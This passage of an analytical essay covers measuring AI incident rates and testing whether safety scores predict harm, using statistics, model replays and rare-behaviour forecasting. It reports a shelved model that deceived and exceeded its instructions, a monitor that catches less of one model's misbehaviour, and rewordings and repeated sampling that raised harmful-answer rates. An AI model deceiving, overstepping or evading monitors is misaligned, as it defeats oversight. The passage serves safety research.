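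Incident records need to state how each incident was detected, a detail that is easy to record but also easy to forget. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential failures look so much like ordinary work that users and organisations overlook them. The article offers a framework but does not estimate how common such failures are. Changes in detection can also distort a trend. Suppose an old model causes 100 incidents and the developer's monitor catches 30% of them. The new model causes 60 over the same amount of use, and an improved monitor catches 80%. The recorded number rises from 30 to 48, although the true number has fallen by 40%. If users complained about one incident in ten throughout, complaints would fall from 10 to 6, matching the true 40% decline. A researcher can see this only if the record separates the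 incidents that the monitor found from those that users reported.

Exposure has to cover the same period as the incidents. A model released in November may have fewer incidents by the end of the year than the one it replaced because people used it for two months instead of ten. Developers should also choose a unit of exposure that suits the harm. A single agent task can include hundreds of actions, so counting tasks could make an agent that takes many actions per task look more dangerous than one that stops early.

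### Privacy, trade secrets and outside access

Exposure raises the fewest privacy problems of these seven fields. A developer can delete conversations after 30 days and still keep a count of them for each version, product and task. The description of what happened is the sensitive part. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include logs with personal details removed, and that developers keep the complete logs for investigators who ask for them. They would let developers delete most logs after an initial period, but keep them longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent has access to a user's accounts.

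Developers have to decide in advance which records to keep. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission considers continuous record-keeping essential because evidence is often scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a company learns of a serious incident.

Linking conversations to medical records would be the nearest equivalent to STRADA and could show what happens to people after they take a chatbot's advice. It would also raise much harder questions about privacy, because a chat history can reveal far more than a crash report, which describes a few seconds on a public road. A chat may include someone's thoughts about suicide, and people might stop seeking help if they feared that a hospital or the police would read it. A safer option is to recruit volunteers who agree to share both their conversations and their medical records. Volunteers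 aren't typical users, so their rate of harm might not apply to everyone, but comparing two models among the same kind of volunteers could still be fair.

Companies will object to revealing exposure because it shows competitors how much people use each product. Publishing a rate instead still reveals usage if the number of incidents is also public. For example, a company with 12 incidents and a rate of four per million tasks must have handled three million tasks. A regulator could collect the full figures and publish only ratios, such as that a new model caused half as many serious incidents per task as the old one. Readers could then check whether a safety score had predicted the direction of the change and roughly its size.

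Secrecy is easier to justify when a report describes how someone misused a model, because the details could help others do the same. This is a reason to withhold descriptions but not counts.

How candidly people report also depends on who receives the reports. American pilots and other aviation staff can report safety problems confidentially to a system that NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. Wei and Heim call this arrangement the gold standard for voluntary reporting outside a regulator. They found that few systems are used successfully both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible, because people report less freely when they might be fined.

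A voluntary system would help people learn about near misses, but it would measure rates poorly because nobody knows what share of events get reported. Validation therefore needs compulsory counts of serious incidents and exposure. AI could have both compulsory reporting of these counts to a regulator and a voluntary, confidential channel run by a body that can't punish anyone. The European Commission has moved slightly in this direction by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

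Even compulsory counts need checking by someone other than the developer. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois will require independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, while California and New York do not require them. The auditors will check whether a company complies with the law, not whether its safety scores predict harm. Ezell and colleagues propose giving investigators of serious incidents secure access to the system, on the company's premises if necessary. They point out that British and American government institutes have already tested an OpenAI model before its release.

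Auditors with that kind of access could also check the incident count. They could draw a random sample of logs, including conversations that no monitor had flagged, and grade them using their own instructions. If the developer had recorded 40 incidents of some kind and the sample implied about 200, anyone using the developer's count would know that it included only about a fifth of the incidents. For harms too rare to turn up in a random sample, the auditors could start from complaints, court cases and news stories, and check how many of those incidents the developer had recorded.

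## Comparing models fairly and counting enough incidents

Even a complete and accurate count of incidents wouldn't show which of two models is safer, because people use different models for different things. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and its public version, Fable 5.1, are the same model. If Mythos had more reported incidents per task, the cause would be something other than the model, perhaps Mythos's looser safeguards, its vetted customers' tasks, or those customers noticing and reporting more incidents.

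Two models can have very different incident rates just because people use them for different tasks. Suppose each causes 20 incidents per million health questions and 2 per million coding tasks. Health questions make up 80% of the first model's use and 20% of the second's, and coding makes up the rest. The first model then causes 16.4 incidents per million tasks and the second 5.6, so the first looks about three times as dangerous even though they are equally safe at both kinds of task.

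Statisticians call this problem confounding. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, explain that it biases comparisons based on usage logs whenever users choose the model themselves. For example, a project's difficulty affects whether an assistant's code works, and it may also affect which assistant the programmer chooses.

Developers can adjust for what their logs record, such as the type of task or account, much as crash researchers adjusted for drivers' age and sex. But the logs don't show what users intend or how carefully they check answers, just as police files don't show how fast the cars were going.

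### One conversation, two models

Crash researchers dealt with unknown speeds by comparing two drivers in the same crash. AI developers can give two models the same conversation, so that whatever makes it risky affects both models. OpenAI does this by replaying past conversations with an old model and a new one.

In some ways this works better than it does for cars. Lie and Tingvall had to correct for weight because colliding cars affect each other, which isn't a problem for two models that answer separately. A developer also knows how many conversations both models handled well, so it can calculate each model's failure rate, not just the ratio between them.

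Comparing two models' flag counts is fair only if the monitor catches the same share of each model's failures. In OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, the monitor raised 73 serious flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for GPT-6 Astra, a fall of 53%. Allowing only for chance, the fall could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 69%. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, the true counts would be about 91 and 57, a fall of 38%.

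Pairing also stops working after the first reply, because each model's answer changes what the user says next. Replays therefore can't measure harms that, unlike a crash, develop over weeks, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

### Assigning users at random

A developer can study whole conversations and what follows them through a staged release, in which some users get the new model before others. If the developer picks those users at random, the two groups will on average have the same tasks, habits and intentions, including any that the logs don't record. OpenAI's early tests of sycophancy in GPT-5 compared groups of users in this way, but measured responses rather than harm.

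The developer should assign each person, rather than each conversation, to a model, because advice from one model can affect what a person later asks the other. It should also count incidents by the group each person was originally assigned to, or people who switch models after a bad experience would disappear from the count. Both groups need the same filters and monitors if the aim is to test whether a score for the bare model predicts harm, but each model should keep its own if the aim is to compare the products people use.

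Randomised experiments disrupt people's use of a product, so developers keep them small. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under certain assumptions, a small experiment is enough if the developer can also replay conversations. The experiment provides r(x, m), the average outcome when a user in situation x receives response m. The replay shows which responses a particular model would give in that situation. The model's expected outcome is then

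average of r(x, m) over the responses m that the model gives in situation x

If the outcome is harm, r serves the same purpose as a risk curve for dummy readings. The ordinary usage logs can make the estimate more precise, but the comparison is valid without them.

The proof covers only single responses, because in a longer conversation a user's unrecorded traits can influence what the model says later. It also assumes that the experiment included responses like the ones the model gives, so the method can't estimate the harm from an entirely new kind of failure. Jin and Syrgkanis used summarising and coding tasks to try ways of combining the data, and harm to users was not the outcome in those tasks.

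### Attackers and new versions

Drivers don't choose to crash into the weakest car, but a fraudster can try several chatbots and keep using the one that helps. Suppose 2% of attacks succeed against model A and 1% against model B. If each faces 500 attacks, A has 10 successful attacks and B has 5. If attackers learn that A is weaker and aim 800 of the 1,000 attacks at it, A has 16 and B has 2. A then has eight times as many successful attacks as B, although each attack is only twice as likely to succeed against it.

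Dividing by the number of attacks would give the true factor of two if the developers can recognise the attacks that failed. But it wouldn't show how much harm a safer model prevents overall. If A's developer fixes the weakness and the attackers move to B, A's incidents will fall by more than the total does. A study of deliberate misuse therefore needs data from several developers. Even random assignment can't keep an attacker on one model, because he can open another account or go to a competitor.

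AI researchers also have much less time than crash researchers, who could collect ten years of deaths because a car's structure doesn't change after it is sold. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna a few weeks later, and was planning GPT-6.1 Astra for October.

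IIHS gets larger samples by combining model years that share a design. AI researchers could combine successive versions of a model, but they would find it harder to know that nothing important has changed, since a few new lines in the system prompt can alter a chatbot's behaviour. Running the old and new models at the same time helps, because news events, school holidays and changes to the product then affect both.

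### Models that were never released

Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests.

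The decision was sensible, but it means nobody will find out whether a model with those scores would have been involved in more incidents. Poorly rated cars stayed on sale, so researchers could count how many of their drivers died. If developers release only models that pass, researchers can compare incidents only among models with similarly good scores.

Statisticians call this range restriction, and it can hide a real relationship. In the larger of the two early Swedish studies, almost all of the drop in risk came between two stars and three. If Sweden had banned two-star cars, the researchers would have seen only the nearly equal risks of three- and four-star cars and might have concluded that star ratings didn't predict risk.

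The size of the effect depends on how much of the range is missing. Let r be the correlation between test failures and incident rates across all the models that developers build. Let u be the spread of test results among released models divided by the spread among all models. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter along its length, the correlation among released models is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

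With r = 0.7 and u = 1/3, this comes to 0.31. A given difference in scores still goes with the same difference in incidents, but the remaining differences in scores are small compared with everything else that affects incidents. Researchers could invert the formula to estimate the full correlation, but only if developers published the scores of the models they rejected.

Developers' other precautions can further distort the relationship between test scores and incidents. If a company releases a model with a worrying score only behind stronger filters, that model may cause fewer incidents than one with a better score and weaker filters. Worse scores would then seem to predict fewer incidents.

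Releasing a model that had failed its tests just to fill this gap would be indefensible. Researchers could replay old conversations through the rejected model to measure how often it misbehaves, though not how often anyone gets hurt. They can also widen the range of scores by running the current tests on older models that are still in use. Other companies' models with worse scores can help too, as long as the study accounts for differences in their users.

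### A handful of related models

Billions of conversations can establish one model's incident rate very precisely, but that rate is only one data point on whether scores predict incidents. Suppose a study of five models finds a correlation of 0.8 between test failures and incident rates. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.28 to 0.99, so test failures may not predict incidents at all. With 72 models, the number of vehicle groups in Teoh and Lund's study of side crashes, the same correlation would have an interval of 0.70 to 0.87.

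Counting correct predictions has the same problem. A worthless test has a one in eight chance of correctly predicting whether incidents will rise or fall at three releases in a row. That chance falls below 5% only when the test must be right at five releases in a row.

Researchers can get more data points by treating each kind of misbehaviour separately, as Williams and colleagues did with nine categories at each of three releases. But the resulting 27 comparisons are not independent. In all eight categories where any model had failed, the failure rate on challenging prompts rose when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5 and fell when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1. One change in training, or in how strictly a model refuses, can probably change the failure rate in many categories at once.

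Models from the same company may also share training data, test designers and graders, so a score that ranks them correctly might not correctly rank another company's models. A convincing study would need models from several developers, all scored on the same tests, with incidents counted under the same definitions.

### How many incidents a comparison needs

Even with perfectly matched users, two models with the same underlying risk will seldom have exactly the same number of incidents. Researchers usually plan a study so that it has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a chosen size (80% power). If both models have the same exposure and incidents are independent, the number of incidents needed from the worse model is about

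7.85 × (1 + 1/R) / (ln R)²

where R is the better model's rate divided by the worse model's, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance and power. The table gives the results for three values of R. A turn is one user message and the model's response.

| Reduction in rate | Incidents needed (worse model against better) | Turns per model if the worse rate is 10 per 100,000 | Turns per model if the worse rate is 1 per 10 million |
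|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 against 25 | 490,000 | 490 million |
| 30% | 150 against 105 | 1.5 million | 1.5 billion |
| 12% | 1,025 against 900 | About 10 million | About 10 billion |

IIHS's small overlap test predicted a 12% reduction in driver deaths in frontal impacts, so a difference of that size can matter. But detecting it takes about seven times as many incidents as detecting a 30% reduction.

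The misbehaviour that OpenAI measured in ChatGPT typically occurred in 10 of every 100,000 responses. At that rate, OpenAI's sample of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 responses would contain about 70 cases. If researchers compared it with an equally large sample from another model, the smallest reduction they could reliably detect would be a little over 40%.

Serious incidents are presumably much rarer. People send language models billions of queries a day, so the largest developers may have enough exposure to measure even a rate of one per 10 million, but they would have trouble finding the incidents. At that rate, 1.5 billion turns would contain 150 real incidents. A grader that flagged one in every 100,000 harmless responses would add 15,000 false alarms. People would have to review the flagged cases, and the grader would also have to miss very few real incidents.

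In a staged release, the groups using the old and new models usually differ in size. If only a small share of users get the new model, the developer knows the old model's incident rate almost exactly from everyone else. Detecting a 30% reduction then requires enough use of the new model to produce about 88 incidents at the old rate. If the new model is 30% safer, about 62 incidents would occur over that amount of use.

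Pairing can further reduce the number of failures a study needs. Suppose two models answer the same conversations and the new one fails 30% less often. If the new model also fails in 40% of the conversations where the old one fails, the study needs only about 79 failures from the old model and 55 from the new one. Being able to give both models the same conversations is an advantage over crash research, where strict pairing left Pastor with 220 usable crashes out of more than 200,000.

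All these figures assume that incidents are independent, which they often aren't. One determined attacker may cause a dozen incidents with the same trick. If observations come in groups of m and their outcomes within a group correlate at ρ, a study needs more observations by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

When observations come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a comparison needs 1.9 times as many as it would if they were independent. Developers seldom publish the information needed to make this correction. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, which reported four failures among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. Users receive individual responses, so they would want to know the rate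 of bad responses.

### What zero failures can show

Showing that a rate is below some limit takes far less data than comparing two rates. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that it passes all n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n prompts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 3/n.

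After 520 prompts without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. Ruling out a rate above one in 10 million would take about 30 million responses without a failure, a fiftieth of the 1.5 billion turns needed to detect a 30% reduction from that rate. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the upper limit after n clean responses doubles from about 3/n to 6/n.

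The rule dates from 1983. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses the same mathematics to calculate how much a clean result, meaning one with no failures, should change someone's mind. If someone is unsure whether a model fails on 1% or 0.5% of prompts, 520 clean prompts raise the odds in favour of the lower rate by a factor of about 14. The factor is only 1.3 if the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, and 1.03 if it is between 0.01% and 0.005%. With 100,000 prompts as a practical maximum, no clean result can double the odds in favour of a rate half as high when the higher rate is below about 1.4 per 100,000.

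A test can also be large enough to show that one model rarely fails but too small to compare two models. If a model has no failures on 299 prompts, a failure rate of 1% or more is implausible. Detecting the difference between a model that fails on 1% of prompts and one that fails on 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model. AdvBench, a widely cited benchmark with 520 prompts, would detect that difference only 23% of the time.

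Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it then fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. But a red team that breaks 90% of both kinds provides no evidence when it fails. Testers can measure how often a red team breaks unsafe models by first having it attack a model known to have the dangerous ability, as a positive control. According to the same analysis, developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. In that analysis, a hundred attacks count as one trial if an expert adapts each to the model's last answer, and counting them separately would inflate the sample size.

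A clean result is also weak evidence of how a model will respond to prompts unlike those in the test. In a comparison of two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks. There seems to be no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

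### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are too rare to turn up in a deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues suggest that future work could look for them by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. If tasks involving payments make up 1% of real use and half of the sample, each failure in them counts as a fiftieth of a failure. This gives a more precise estimate if most failures occur in those tasks, but it won't help if testers have misjudged where the risk is.

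Another approach is to learn from prompts that haven't failed yet. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal on the first try may get dangerous instructions on the thousandth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given prompt produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. They found that the highest probabilities in a set of prompts grow fairly regularly as the set gets larger, so a tester can extrapolate to larger sets.

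The tester first estimates the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln p). The tester then takes the ten highest scores and plots each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, gives reason to expect these points to fall roughly on a straight line. The tester fits that line and extends it to the number of prompts expected after release.

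On such a line, the logarithm of p shrinks towards zero by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 works once in a million tries (10^−6) and the worst in 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should have an exponent of about −2.7, and the worst in 100,000 about −1.8, or roughly one success in 60 tries. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would probably have found nothing.

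A developer may care more about whether the behaviour will happen at all. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p1 to pn and each gets one response, the chance of at least one bad response is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn)

This can be high even when no single prompt is likely to work.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had an AI model write up to 100,000 prompts for each substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some were much further off, so the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72%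 of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance.

Most of these tests tracked the probability of one particular dangerous sentence because that takes little computation, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In another experiment, the researchers sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but the experiment covered fewer prompts and mostly higher probabilities.

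Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made complete responses cheaper to study. They altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often. They then sampled from the unsafe version and multiplied each harmful response by

probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version

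The average of these weights, counting harmless responses as zero, estimates how often the real model would respond harmfully. For example, if 200 of 500 responses are harmful and each harmful one is 4,000 times less likely under the real model, the estimate is 0.4/4,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

Their results also show that a single response per prompt can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once. When it answered each 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen 2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%. Rewording a request had an even larger effect. When another AI model rephrased a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes in 25 ways, one version raised the chance that a third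 model, Phi-4, would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

To test forecasts, Angell and colleagues pooled 7,725 reworded requests, estimated the risk for a random 30% of them and predicted the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because nearly every original request would have had versions in both groups, and the second group was little more than twice the size of the first.

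Jones and colleagues forecast for sets of prompts at most about a thousand times larger than the test set. Forecasting real use would require a much longer extrapolation, such as from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones, and a line fitted to ten points could be far off at that distance. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights and relies on a fallible AI grader, and they studied only single replies from small models that don't reason before answering. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes an estimator that doesn't require the weights, which would make it easier for outsiders to check a developer's forecast.

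Nobody appears to have compared such a forecast with incidents in real use. Developers could start with misbehaviour, because Jones and colleagues suggest using their method for monitoring as well as for testing before release. A developer could use the first week's conversations to forecast the highest elicitation probability after ten weeks, then check the forecast against what happened. Real conversations would replace the artificial prompts, and the developer could update the forecast as users and attackers changed what they asked.
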